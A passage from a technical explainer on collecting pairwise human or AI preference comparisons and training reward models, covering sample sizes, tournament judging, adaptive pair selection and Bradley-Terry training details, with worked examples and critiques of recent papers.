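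Exact selection is even harder in larger sets because the scores lie closer together. For the top 100 of 1,000 responses, the gap at the cutoff is about a tenth as large. The number of comparisons needed then grows by a factor of about 1,500, instead of the 15 in the first table.

Chen and Suh point out that a complete ranking requires a large enough gap between every pair of neighbors. Among the 100 responses in the running case, the smallest of the 99 gaps is typically about 0.0004 logits, which corresponds to a win rate of 50.01%. No realistic number of comparisons would reveal that difference, and it would hardly matter in practice.

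For most purposes, a response close to the best is good enough. With an R-squared of 0.6, the response with the highest fitted score would be about 1.9 logits above the average, compared with 2.5 for the true best. With an R-squared of 0.9, which takes about 2,500 comparisons, the top-scoring response would be about 2.4 logits above the average. A target R-squared is therefore a more sensible basis for choosing the number of comparisons than exact selection, unless mistakes at the cutoff are unusually serious.

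### Evidence from comparative judgement

Education researchers have the most experience with choosing how many comparisons to collect. In comparative judgement, assessors compare pieces of student work, called scripts, in pairs, and a Bradley-Terry fit turns their choices into scores. Kinnear and colleagues list two early rules of thumb. Wheadon recommended collecting five times as many comparisons as there are scripts, and Bisson and colleagues recommended at least ten times as many. Since each comparison involves two scripts, the average script appears in 10 comparisons under the first rule (k = 10) and at least 20 under the second (k = 20).

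*A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) bases its advice on data from 49 assessments. Kinnear and colleagues concluded from their 101 data sets that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. Their figure is also the total number of comparisons divided by the number of items, so k = 20.

| Source | k | Total for 100 responses | Aim |
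|---|---|---|---|
| Verhavert and colleagues | 10–14 | 500–700 | Reliability of 0.70 |
| Verhavert and colleagues | 26–37 | 1,300–1,850 | Reliability of 0.90 |
| Kinnear and colleagues | 20 | 1,000 | Scale separation reliability (SSR) of at least 0.8 |
| *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* | 41 | 2,050 | A trustworthy estimate of the reliability |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the two ways of counting, which differ by a factor of two that is easy to overlook. At one point, Kinnear and colleagues equate k = 20 with multiplying the number of items by 20, although by their own definition they should multiply by 10.

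The targets also differ. According to the R-squared formula, raising reliability from 0.70 to 0.80 takes 1.7 times as many comparisons. Multiplying the 10 to 14 of Verhavert and colleagues by 1.7 gives 17 to 24, a range that includes the 20 of Kinnear and colleagues. The figure of 41 is for measuring reliability accurately in the hardest simulated case, which had 20 items and a true variance of 0.5. Depending on the conditions and the margin of error, the number needed in the simulations ranged from 15 to more than 200 comparisons per item.

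The spread of the scores accounts for further differences. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* used a realistic variance of 1.59, based on 1,224 comparisons of 135 student texts, which is a spread of about 1.26 logits. With that spread, the formula gives k = 9 for a reliability of 0.70 and k = 35 for 0.90. The first value is slightly below Verhavert and colleagues' range for 0.70, as expected because the formula is optimistic at low k. The second is within their range for 0.90.

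In three data sets analyzed by Kinnear and colleagues, members of the public compared cold-brew coffees, ice creams and pizzas. Each item appeared in more than 100 comparisons, but SSR stayed below 0.8. By the formula, this corresponds to a spread of at most about 0.4 logits. The spread was probably small because people's tastes differ. SSR could also stay low for language model responses if they are similar in quality or if different people prefer different ones.

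The evidence for a specific threshold of k = 20 is fairly weak. Among the 64 data sets without adaptive pair selection, those with k between 20 and 37 were not significantly more reliable than those with lower k. The number of comparisons per item explained only 28% of the variation in SSR and 27% of the variation in split-half correlations. At k = 20, Kinnear and colleagues' regression predicts a split-half correlation of about 0.66, or 0.79 after the Spearman-Brown correction. This supports 0.8 as a typical result at k = 20, but an individual study's result could be much higher or lower.

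Verhavert and colleagues also found that reliability was more likely to plateau with experts and peers than with novices. Once reliability plateaus, extra comparisons improve it little.

Kinnear and colleagues wondered whether a fixed k would still be enough for very large sets. With 10,000 responses and k = 20, people would compare only about 0.2% of the possible pairs. The formula predicts the same R-squared as for 100 responses if the spread is the same. Very large studies with human judges would be a useful test, since the theory assumes that everyone judges by the same scores.

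For the running case, 1,000 comparisons would be a reasonable plan, and the existing 500 are at the low end of the published advice. If the spread is unknown, it can be estimated with a pilot study in which two people judge the same random pairs. The earlier table of accuracy ceilings gives the spread that corresponds to their rate of agreement, assuming there are no lasting differences in taste. Estimating the spread from the fitted scores takes more data. In the simulations, estimating the variance accurately took an average of 24 to 119 comparisons per item, depending on the number of items and the true variance.

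### When a model compares the candidates

The number of comparisons also matters after training if a language model judges n candidate responses in pairs, because each new prompt requires new comparisons. A neural reward model needs only n evaluations per prompt.

Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, describe the cost of comparing all pairs as a bottleneck in reinforcement learning. Tournaments and comparisons with a single reference response are cheaper:

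| Method | Judgments | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | n(n − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 | 2,016 |
| Swiss tournament | About (n/2) log₂ n | 12 | 32 | 192 |
| Double elimination | About 2n | 16 | 32 | 128 |
| Knockout | n − 1 | 7 | 15 | 63 |
| One candidate as the reference | n − 1 | 7 | 15 | 63 |
| Separate scores | n | 8 | 16 | 64 |

A knockout takes n − 1 judgments because each match eliminates one candidate, though Song and colleagues give a higher figure, roughly n log n, for the knockout in an earlier system. One wrong judgment can eliminate the best candidate. If the best candidate has an 80% chance of winning each match, it survives three rounds against seven rivals 51% of the time, but six rounds against 63 rivals only 26% of the time. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) reports that early elimination was rarely a concern in practice.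 Its system decided each match by a majority vote of several judges, each looking at a different aspect, which should reduce wrong judgments.

Double elimination removes a candidate only after two losses. In *ArenaRL* (2026), double elimination with random starting positions ranked candidates less accurately than a knockout seeded by comparing the candidates with a reference. Both took about 2n comparisons for n candidates, so seeding apparently improved accuracy more than letting candidates stay in after one loss.

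A Swiss tournament pairs candidates with similar records and eliminates nobody. *SABER-Math* (2026) used one to rank 150 candidates per query with 1,500 comparisons, again 20 per candidate, instead of the 11,175 needed to compare every pair. The resulting ranking ordered about 700 pairs (6%) differently from the ranking based on all pairs. This measures agreement with the exhaustive ranking, so it doesn't count mistakes that both rankings share.

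With a single reference, each candidate is compared only once, which places it above or below the reference. That isn't enough to rank candidates on the same side of the reference unless the judge also reports how strong its preference is. The method works better for ranking models over many prompts. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) compared 22 models on 750 prompts, which took 16,500 judgments with one reference model and 173,250 with all pairs.

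A reference of average quality is a good choice because lopsided comparisons provide little information. If the reference is 3 logits better than the candidate, measuring the gap takes more than five times as many comparisons as it would if the two were equally good.

Comparing all pairs doesn't necessarily produce better selections than scoring each response separately. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested both methods on sets of four responses. The table gives recovery, the study's measure of how well the judge selected responses.

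| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, separate scores | Recovery, all pairs | Tokens, separate scores | Tokens, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 199,087 | 478,549 |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 180,389 | 370,950 |

Comparing all pairs took six calls per prompt instead of four, but used more than twice as many tokens (the units of text a language model processes), partly because each call contained two responses. The samples are small, and the same study found large gains from pairwise judgments with only two candidates, so developers need to test the judge on their own task before paying to compare all pairs.

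Song and colleagues use human preferences between pairs of responses to train a language model that writes a critique and a score for one response at a time. They aim to keep the benefits of pairwise training while avoiding the extra computation of pairwise judging. For each pair, the model generates several scores for each response, and training rewards it when the preferred response scores higher. Each score for one response can be compared with every score for the other by simple arithmetic, so ten scores per response provide 100 comparisons from 20 model outputs. On standard benchmarks, the trained judges performed nearly as well as leading pairwise judges. When used to train other language models, they did better than pairwise judges and needed much less computation.

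## Random pairs compared with chosen pairs

Random sampling uses many comparisons on pairs in which one response is clearly better. An analyst can instead use earlier answers to choose the next pairs. In the running case, even perfect choices would improve the scores only modestly. Choosing pairs can help much more when responses vary widely in quality or when the aim is to find the best one.

### The information in one comparison

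The standard errors of fitted scores come from giving each comparison a weight of p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first response wins. This weight is the information that the answer provides about the score gap, and it is largest for evenly matched responses, even though their answers are the hardest to predict. An answer's variance is p(1 − p), but so is the sensitivity of the win rate to the gap. Information is the squared sensitivity divided by the variance, so the sensitivity counts twice:

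[p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)

How much an analyst can gain by matching responses evenly depends on the spread of the scores.

| Spread (logits) | Average information, random pair | Largest possible gain from even matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 0.18 | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 0.12 | 2.1 times |
| 3 | 0.09 | 2.9 times |

In the running case, 500 perfectly matched comparisons would give as much information as about 685 random ones. By the earlier approximation, score R-squared would rise from 0.65 to 0.71. The best responses would benefit more. A response 2.5 logits above the mean gets only about 0.085 units of information from a random comparison, and a perfectly matched one would nearly triple that.

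Perfect matching requires knowing the true scores, which the comparisons are meant to estimate. At the start, all the estimates are equal, so the first pairs can be random. Even after 500 comparisons, a typical score in the running case has an uncertainty of about 0.6 logits when fitted with a suitable penalty. The true gap between two responses with equal fitted scores then has a standard deviation of about 0.85 logits, and comparing them yields 0.22 on average. This achieves only about half of the possible improvement over random pairs.

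### The pattern of comparisons

Choosing the most even pairs can also make the estimates less accurate. Suppose an analyst knew the order of the 100 responses and had people compare each one only with its neighbors, five times per pair. Nearly every comparison would carry the full 0.25, but the comparison graph would be a chain, and errors would add up along it. The table gives the approximate standard error of the gap between two responses picked at random.

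| Pattern | Comparisons | Standard error (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of neighbors, 5 comparisons per link | 495 | 5.2 |
| Every response against one average response, 5 times each | 495 | 1.4 |
| Random pairs, about 10 comparisons per response | 500 | 1.1 |

The chain measures the gap between neighbors with a standard error of 0.9, slightly better than random pairs do. It is useless for comparing distant responses, because dozens of uncertain links separate them. Random pairs connect all parts of the scale by many short routes. A good selection method has to keep some of those routes while avoiding the most lopsided pairs.

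### Three selection methods

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, adapt the Swiss tournament. Their version, Swiss InfoGain, pairs responses by p(1 − p) instead of by similar records:

1. Give every response the same rating and have people compare random pairs.
2. Update each rating with the Elo rule, which adds K × (actual result − expected result). K sets the size of the step.
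3. Use the new ratings to calculate p(1 − p) for every possible pair.
4. Have people compare the pairs with the highest values, and discard pairs with predictable results.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no informative pairs remain.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used an adaptive method to study the preferences of language models. They had 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, which make 124,750 possible pairs. Their procedure has a similar loop:

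1. Ask the language model which of two outcomes it prefers, in both orders, and combine the answers into a probability.
2. Fit a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome has its own mean and its own variance.
3. Choose further pairs that are likely to be informative, ask about them and update the fit.

Because each outcome has its own variance, a win rate near 50% is not enough to identify a useful pair. An outcome with a large variance has win rates near 50% against many opponents, but each answer provides little information about its mean. Mazeika and colleagues report that their method was more accurate than random sampling with the same number of queries.

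This approach suits language models because their choices can be very consistent and they answer immediately, so waiting for one round before choosing the next adds little delay. If the 94.4% average accuracy of Zhou and Ackerman's fits is close to the ceiling and the scores are normally distributed, the spread of the scores is about 7 logits. A random pair would then carry only about 0.04 units of information, and perfect matching could increase that sixfold. Human judgments of similar responses offer much less room for improvement.

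Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*, start with a pool of response pairs and try to predict which response people prefer in each. They represent a pair by the difference between the two responses' numerical features. The score gap is a weighted sum of those differences, so a label on one pair also helps to predict others. Their experimental-design method works as follows:

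1. Collect a warm-up set that limits the uncertainty about every pair, and fit the weights.
2. List the pairs whose direction is still unsettled.
3. Decide how often to label each pair in the pool so that the largest uncertainty among the unsettled pairs becomes as small as possible.
4. Collect those labels, refit and remove every pair whose estimated gap exceeds a threshold.
5. Halve the threshold and repeat from step 3 until the list is empty.
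6. Have people label all the pairs chosen in steps 3 to 5 again, and fit the final model to the new labels alone.

The last step doubles the number of labels needed in the main phase. It is necessary because the confidence interval formula assumes that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the labels. Zhao and Jun prove that if the preferences follow the assumed model and no gap is zero, the final model gets every pair in the pool right with high probability.

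They also offer a simpler greedy rule, which labels the pair with the largest value of

width of the confidence interval on each side − |estimated gap|

Suppose one pair has an estimated gap of 3 ± 2 logits and another has 0.2 ± 0.5. The rule scores them −1 and 0.3, so it selects the second pair. The first gap is more uncertain, but its direction is already clear. Selecting by uncertainty alone would favor the first pair, while selecting by the smallest gap alone would keep returning to small gaps even after their sizes were well established.

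The difference can be large in theory. Suppose there are 100 pairs that provide no information about each other, 99 with a gap of 1 logit and one with a gap of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule based only on uncertainty needs about 100/0.1² = 10,000 labels, and the greedy rule needs about 100 + 1/0.1² = 200. But the greedy rule never collects a fresh set of labels, so its confidence intervals don't have the guarantee from step 6.

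### Checking the Swiss tournament result

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos simulated 100 items with true values drawn from a normal distribution (mean 1,000, standard deviation 200) and measured the correlation between true and estimated values. Counting wins over all 4,950 pairs gave a correlation of about 0.96. Most other methods used around 550 comparisons, a ninth as many. With that number, Swiss InfoGain reportedly did better than counting wins over all pairs. It also did better than a Bradley-Terry fit to random pairs.

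The size of that result is hard to accept. The simulation's noise depends on the Elo formula, and the printed one is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−difference/400))

The paper gives win rates of 64%, 72% and about 90% for gaps of 100, 200 and 400 points, but its printed formula gives 56%, 62% and 73%. The usual Elo formula, with 10 in place of e, gives 64%, 76% and 91%, so it was probably the intended one. The spread is 1.15 logits under the usual formula and 0.5 under the printed one.

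With 550 comparisons, each item appears 11 times on average. Even if every comparison carried the maximum information of 0.25, the correlation would reach only about 0.89 with the usual formula and 0.64 with the printed one. Exceeding 0.96 would take at least 1,700 comparisons with the usual formula. According to a later passage in the paper, Swiss InfoGain needed "less than 2500 pairs" on average, which would allow a correlation of about 0.97. The printed algorithm doesn't show how many comparisons were used, because it sorts all the pairs by information but includes no rule for dropping any. Swiss InfoGain probably used far more comparisons than the methods it beat in the first experiment.

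The simulated ties also weaken the case for even matches. Two equal items tied a third of the time, and ties became rarer as the gap grew. With each tie counted as half a win, the information from an even match is only about 0.17 under the usual Elo formula, compared with 0.23 for a gap of 100 points and 0.21 for a gap of 200. The pairs with the highest p(1 − p) were therefore not the most informative in this simulation.

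The Bradley-Terry baseline used a single implementation, which started all scores at zero and took 20 small gradient steps. With 11 comparisons per item, that moves the scores roughly 40% of the way to their maximum-likelihood values. Stopping early isn't necessarily harmful, because it resembles a penalty on large scores and keeps the scores of undefeated items finite, but it only partly corrects the scores for the strength of opponents. The comparison changes both the pairs and the scoring method, so a fairer test would fit the same penalized model to random pairs and to the Swiss pairs.

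The simulation still provides some evidence for choosing pairs, because Elo ratings did poorly with random pairs and well with Swiss InfoGain. But matching items with similar ratings wasn't enough by itself, since a mix of random rounds and ordinary Swiss rounds, also scored with Elo, did worse than the Bradley-Terry fit.

### Trials with language model data

Zhao and Jun tested their greedy rule on HH-RLHF. They converted the responses to features with a small frozen language model, Gemma 2, and trained only the weights on those features. They added labels in batches of 50 and averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data. The greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random sampling and four other selection rules. A rule that only reduced overall uncertainty did well early but improved little after that. The rule that chose the most even pairs started slowly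 and nearly caught up.

They also used the trained reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models, used as judges, favored the greedy rule's picks over those of every alternative at all three labeling budgets, although some confidence intervals included zero.

In a synthetic test of the experimental-design method, always choosing the most evenly matched pair did much worse than every other rule, including random sampling. The pool had 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, and the hard pairs all shared one additional feature direction. Choosing the most even pair used most of the labels on the hard group and left the estimates for many easy pairs uncertain. The experimental-design method did best, but the reported results used 10,048 and 20,000 labels for 100 pairs, far more than most projects could afford.

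Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose all the pairs before anyone labels them. They use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model from comparisons without training a separate reward model. They look for pairs that measure the parameters with the most influence on the model's output. Suppose an error in one parameter does nine times as much damage as the same error in another, and each comparison measures only one of them. Splitting the labels equally gives a total error proportional to 9/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 20. Using 75% of them on the first parameter reduces this to 9/0.75 + 1/0.25 = 16, the minimum.

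Han and colleagues prove that this kind of total determines, up to constants, both DPO's error and the lowest error any method could achieve. Calculating it requires the final model, which doesn't exist yet, so they substitute the original model from before preference training. In their simulations, pairs chosen with this substitute did nearly as well as pairs chosen with the true answer, and both beat uniformly random pairs. Choosing responses that the original model was likely to write did worse than random.

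Their tests on real language models had weaker baselines:

| Task | Labels | Choice available | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, choosing prompts | 175 | 1,000 prompts with two responses each | First 175 prompts |
| Film reviews, choosing responses | 175 | 8 responses to each of 175 prompts | Two arbitrary responses per prompt |
| HH-RLHF | 80,400 or 96,480 | 160,800 pairs | Arbitrary pairs |

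The chosen pairs gave better results in all three tasks. But neither the first 175 prompts in a file nor "arbitrary" pairs are necessarily a random sample. In the HH-RLHF test, the budgets were 50% and 60% of the pool, so the two training sets probably shared about half or more of their pairs. A consistent improvement despite that overlap is encouraging, but a comparison with several random samples would be more convincing.

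In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about a different procedure, online DPO, in which the language model keeps writing new responses during training and an AI judge compares them. Their active selection rule picked the prompts where the model's responses were most uncertain, then the pairs with the widest estimated reward gap. Across 27 combinations of model, judge and task, with three runs each, random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 and active selection in 10. Random selection won all six combinations that used judges from the GPT-5 family. The table shows three of those six, in which a 7-billion-parameter model learned to follow instructions. The win rates are against the same model before DPO.

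| Judge | Random pairs | Chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

Active selection took about 181 seconds per round of selection and training, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. Its one advantage was that it better preserved accuracy on general benchmarks when the smaller Gemma model trained for harmlessness with either of two older reward models as the judge. Random selection lowered average accuracy by 10 to 12 percentage points, with very large differences between runs, while active selection left it almost unchanged. Win rates were also unreliable in that setting, as one model ended up writing only empty responses while its win rate rose above 70%.

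These trials don't contradict each other, because their selection rules and settings differ. Zhao and Jun looked for preferences that were still in doubt, and Han and colleagues looked for pairs that covered the important parameters. Oh and colleagues picked pairs with wide gaps, nearly the opposite of even matching, so their result is weak evidence against the other two rules. The supply of pairs also differed. A fixed pool can contain many redundant pairs for a selection rule to avoid, but online training keeps producing new responses from the current model. Oh and colleagues suggest that this already makes random pairs informative. They also used AI judges to label the pairs. If people supplied the labels, a few minutes of extra computation would matter less, but the rule would still have to improve the results.

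### Pairing the best response with a random one or the worst

Developers often sample several responses to a prompt, score them with an existing reward model and build training pairs from the ranking. Suppose there are eight responses with a spread of 1 logit and the scores rank them correctly. The possible pairs differ considerably:

| Pair | Average gap (logits) | How often people prefer the better one | Information |
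|---|---|---|---|
| Two random responses | 1.1 | 73% | 0.18 |
| Best and second best | 0.6 | 63% | 0.22 |
| Best and a random other | 1.6 | 81% | 0.14 |
| Best and worst | 2.8 | 93% | 0.06 |

Best-against-worst pairs have the most reliable labels but give the least information about the size of the quality gap. They mainly teach a model to recognize obvious failures. If the worst response is both off topic and short, the model can get the pair right by learning either difference. These pairs don't train it to choose between two good responses, which it will need to do when selecting the best of several candidates.

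Pairing the best response with a random other one covers more of the quality range than pairing it with the worst. Over many prompts, the rejected responses include poor, average and nearly excellent ones, so the model learns what separates the best response from a typical one, but it is never trained to order two ordinary responses. For each prompt, the comparison graph is a star with the best response at the center, whereas best-against-worst pairs leave the other six responses unconnected.

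If the labels come from the ranking itself, the top response wins every time. Separate scores for these responses would then have no finite maximum-likelihood values, and a neural reward model could predict win rates that are too extreme. Labels from people would avoid this because people would sometimes disagree with the ranking. Errors in the original scores also make the true gap between the apparent best and worst responses smaller. If those scores have an R-squared of 0.6, the gap averages about 2.2 logits instead of 2.8.

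### When random pairs are the better choice

Random pairs are easier to collect in parallel. If each comparison takes two to three minutes, ten annotators could finish the 500 in the running case in about two hours. An adaptive method has to wait for the answers after every round. Large batches shorten the delay, but the program then chooses many pairs from the same outdated estimates. Chosen pairs can also be labeled in parallel if they are all chosen before labeling starts, as in Han and colleagues' method, but that method needs numerical features of the responses and a suitable starting model.

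A test set should be random even if the training pairs aren't. In the running example, the accuracy ceiling is about 73% on random pairs but about 65% on pairs whose fitted scores are equal after the first 500 comparisons. If the program picks pairs at random with known, unequal probabilities, an analyst can correct for this by weighting each result by one divided by its pair's probability. This correction is impossible if some pairs had no chance of being picked.

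Choosing pairs based on earlier answers also makes the usual error bars less trustworthy and inflates scale separation reliability. If one score per response can't describe the preferences, the best-fitting scores depend on which pairs are compared.

Random pairs are also easier to reuse. A selection rule chooses pairs that are informative for one model at one stage of training, but different pairs may be informative for a later model. Pairs drawn uniformly from the same responses remain a fair sample for fitting a new model, comparing two models or checking for cycles.

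For the running case, it makes sense to collect the first 500 comparisons at random. If the aim is to find the best response, the next few hundred could compare closely matched pairs among the 20 or so leading responses, with a separate random set for testing. If the aim is to estimate all the scores or predict typical preferences, random pairs are the simpler choice, because perfect selection could save at most about a quarter of the comparisons.

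## Training a network to score responses it has not seen

To score responses that nobody has compared, a neural reward model has to learn which features of a text predict whether it will win a comparison. Its training comparisons therefore have to cover those features.

### From text to a score

Developers start with a pretrained language model, which has already learned to predict text. The model splits text into short units called tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers, its hidden state, which also reflects the tokens before it. According to Lambert, developers usually turn this model into a reward model by adding a linear layer, which multiplies each number in the last token's hidden state by a weight and adds up the results to get the score. The last token suits this because only its hidden state can reflect the whole prompt and response.

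The new layer is small. Llama-3.2-3B has about 3 billion parameters, and its hidden states have 3,072 numbers, so the layer needs only 3,072 weights. Training usually adjusts the rest of the model as well, but researchers sometimes freeze the language model and train only the new layer, which takes much less compute.

The network scores the two responses in a comparison separately, reading the prompt before each one. The penalty is the same as for per-response scores:

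−log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected))

where σ is the Bradley-Terry formula that turns a gap into a probability.

The starting model also matters. Wang and colleagues got better results from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions, than from the version without that training or from the much larger Nemotron-4 340B.

### One training step

Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers. The first measures how directly a response answers the question, and the second measures its length. Real hidden states rarely have such clear meanings. The layer's weights are 0.5 and 0.8, and a person has preferred a direct response to a long one.

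| Response | Hidden state | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | (1.0, 0.5) | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Rejected | (0.4, 1.5) | 1.40 | 1.32 |
| New, never compared | (0.5, 1.4) | 1.37 | 1.30 |

The step works as follows:

1. The score gap is 0.90 − 1.40 = −0.50, so the model gives the chosen response a 38% chance of winning. The penalty is −log 0.378 ≈ 0.97.
2. The size of the correction is 1 − 0.378 ≈ 0.62, the probability that the model gave to the wrong result.
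3. The hidden states differ by (0.6, −1.0). With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights change by 0.1 × 0.62 × (0.6, −1.0) ≈ (0.037, −0.062).
4. The new weights are 0.537 and 0.738. The gap shrinks to −0.42, the predicted chance rises to 40% and the penalty falls to 0.92.

The third response loses 0.07 points although nobody has judged it, because its hidden state resembles that of the rejected response. A mistaken judgment would change the scores of similar responses in the same way.

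Surprising answers cause the largest corrections. The factor in step 2 is 0.05 when the model scores the chosen response 3 logits above the other, and 0.95 when it scores the chosen response 3 logits below. Careless answers on easy pairs therefore have an outsized effect on training, as they do on log loss.

In practice, each step averages the corrections from many pairs, and the learning rate is much lower. Wang and colleagues used rates between 0.000001 and 0.000003. The correction also changes the parameters that produce the hidden states, so the network can learn to represent differences that the original model did not.

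### Epochs, batches and drifting scores

Lambert reports that developers most often train reward models for a single epoch, or one pass through the training data, to avoid overfitting. In the running example, about 27% of answers favor the worse response, and a large network that saw those answers repeatedly could memorize them. If every prompt in the single epoch is new, the penalty calculated just before each step is also a fair measure of how well the current model predicts unseen comparisons. The penalty no longer measures this once pairs repeat.

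Even a single epoch can cause overfitting, as it did with the InstructGPT reward model until its developers kept each prompt's pairs in one batch and averaged the penalties. Averaging gives each pair from a ranking of nine responses a weight of 1/36, compared with 1/6 for a ranking of four. This kind of overfitting doesn't arise if each prompt has only one pair.

Another option is to treat the whole ranking as one observation. Lambert describes a loss, used by the developers of the early Starling models, that is based on the Plackett-Luce model. This model treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the judge picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. If three responses have scores of 1, 0 and −1, the judge picks the first with probability e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰ + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.67, then picks the second over the third with probability 0.73. The whole ranking has a probability of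 about 0.49, and the penalty is −log 0.49. With two responses, the penalty is the same as the Bradley-Terry penalty.

Batch size seems to affect how much computation training takes more than it affects quality. Liu and colleagues, who built the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, raised the batch size from 256 to 10,240 pairs and switched to a constant learning rate. Final performance didn't change, but training took about 35% less computation.

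Scores can also drift during training, because the penalty depends only on gaps and leaves the overall level free. One of Wang and colleagues' models gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench. A common remedy, called centering, adds a small multiple of the squared scores to the penalty:

c × (s(chosen)² + s(rejected)²)

This works like the ridge penalty on per-response scores. For a single pair with a true gap of 1 logit, c = 0.01 would shrink the fitted gap to about 0.95.

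In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested centering on reward models trained without human comparisons. They split text from mathematical web pages into openings and continuations. For each opening, they treated the true continuation as the chosen response and continuations from other passages in the batch as rejected responses. Compared with the untrained reward model, accuracy on RewardBench v2, a harder successor to RewardBench, rose by 7.7 points with centering and 6.4 points without it.

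The benefit of centering was clearer when the models were used to select answers to math problems. Selection raised the best accuracy by more than 5 points with centering and by 2.8 without it. As the number of candidates grew, the uncentered model's accuracy declined and eventually fell below that of random choice, probably because a few responses had spuriously high scores. Labels from web text are noisier than human comparisons, so centering may help less with ordinary preference data. Trying it has little downside, though, as long as c is small.

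### Ratings, margins and classifiers

A network can also learn from ratings, usually by regression, which minimizes the squared difference between the network's score and the rating. Wang and colleagues compared regression with Bradley-Terry training, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter model and using ratings and preferences collected for the same prompts and responses.

| Training | RewardBench score |
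|---|---|
| Regression on five qualities, such as correctness and verbosity | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness alone | 93.0 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

The difference between 93.0 and 92.7 is too small to matter on a benchmark of about 3,000 pairs. Wang and colleagues conclude that the type of data matters little if training uses all the information in it, including the strength of preferences. Their combined model did best, which suggests that ratings and preferences contain somewhat different information.

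Moving the combined model's parameters further in the direction in which the second stage of training had changed them raised its score by 0.4 points, to 94.1. This gain is weak evidence for the technique because nearly 30 step sizes were tried.

Regression also fixes the level of the scores. A helpfulness score of 3 on the 0-to-4 scale means "mostly helpful" for any prompt, so a developer can discard every response below a threshold, which Bradley-Terry scores don't allow. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that turning existing ratings into preferences worked relatively badly as a substitute for collecting preferences directly.

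The evidence for changing the Bradley-Terry penalty is mixed. The Llama 2 team used a margin based on how strong each preference was. According to Lambert, the Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale. Liu and colleagues compared several 27-billion-parameter reward models based on Gemma 2, and those with modified penalties had lower average scores across benchmarks than the original Skywork model, though the comparison covers only one model family. The plain penalty is a sensible default, and weighting by preference strength is worth testing if the data include it.

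Classification is a simpler alternative. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of their earlier work, label each response separately as a winner or a loser. A standard classifier with a logistic output then minimizes

−log σ(s(chosen)) − log σ(−s(rejected))

If the classifier labels both the winner and the loser correctly, it also puts them in the right order. The method works with ordinary classification software, including decision trees. Sun and colleagues report good results in a study of more than 12,000 training runs, with six language models and different amounts of label noise.

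The resulting scores instead estimate a response's log-odds of beating a typical opponent. In the running case, a response 1 logit above the average beats a random opponent about 70% of the time, so its classification score would be about 0.84. The order of the responses stays the same, but predicted win rates become less extreme. The method is less attractive if opponents vary in strength, because a win against a weak response gets the same label as a win against a strong one, and the penalty doesn't correct for that.

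Sun and colleagues also question the practice of comparing only responses to the same prompt. A network scores every prompt-response pair on one scale, so it can also be trained on judgments of whether one answer suits its prompt better than another answer suits a different prompt. Such comparisons would also fix the constant that could otherwise be added to all of a prompt's scores without changing the predicted preferences between its responses.

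Pairing responses across prompts could also widen the spread, by about 16% in the data set where 26% of the variance in helpfulness lay between prompts. This would help most when responses to the same prompt are nearly identical. But judging a recipe against a poem is an unfamiliar task, and people may partly judge which prompt was easier. Same-prompt pairs are safer for human annotators unless a pilot study shows that annotators can judge cross-prompt pairs consistently.

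### Reward models that write their judgments

A generative reward model outputs its judgment as text, often after an explanation. It can compare two responses or grade one at a time. A capable language model can do this without training on any comparisons because it can follow written instructions, whereas a network with a new scoring layer must be trained before its scores are meaningful.

Wang and colleagues trained generative models and models with a scoring layer on the same collection. On RewardBench, generative models that wrote a justification before their verdict scored up to 88.1, and one that only named the winner scored 90.0. Every model with a scoring layer scored higher. Wang and colleagues suspect that comparing two responses at once is harder than scoring one at a time. All the models date from 2024 and learned from only about 6,600 tasks, so the result doesn't show how current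 language models would do.

The difference in computation is more fundamental. Scoring a response with the extra layer takes about as much computation as generating one token, while a written comparison can require generating hundreds of tokens. Explanations are useful when a person makes the final decision, but reinforcement learning requires scores for huge numbers of responses.

### Features instead of responses

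Suppose the true score is a weighted sum of d known features, such as accuracy and clarity. The network then has to learn d weights, and every comparison provides information about them, whichever two responses it involves. The fit is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the features. With w again as the average information in a random comparison (about 0.18 in the running case), the error in the gap between two typical responses has a variance of roughly

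d / (nw)

where n is the total number of comparisons.

| What the comparisons have to determine | d | Standard error of a gap after 500 comparisons | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of ten features | 10 | 0.33 logits | 500 |
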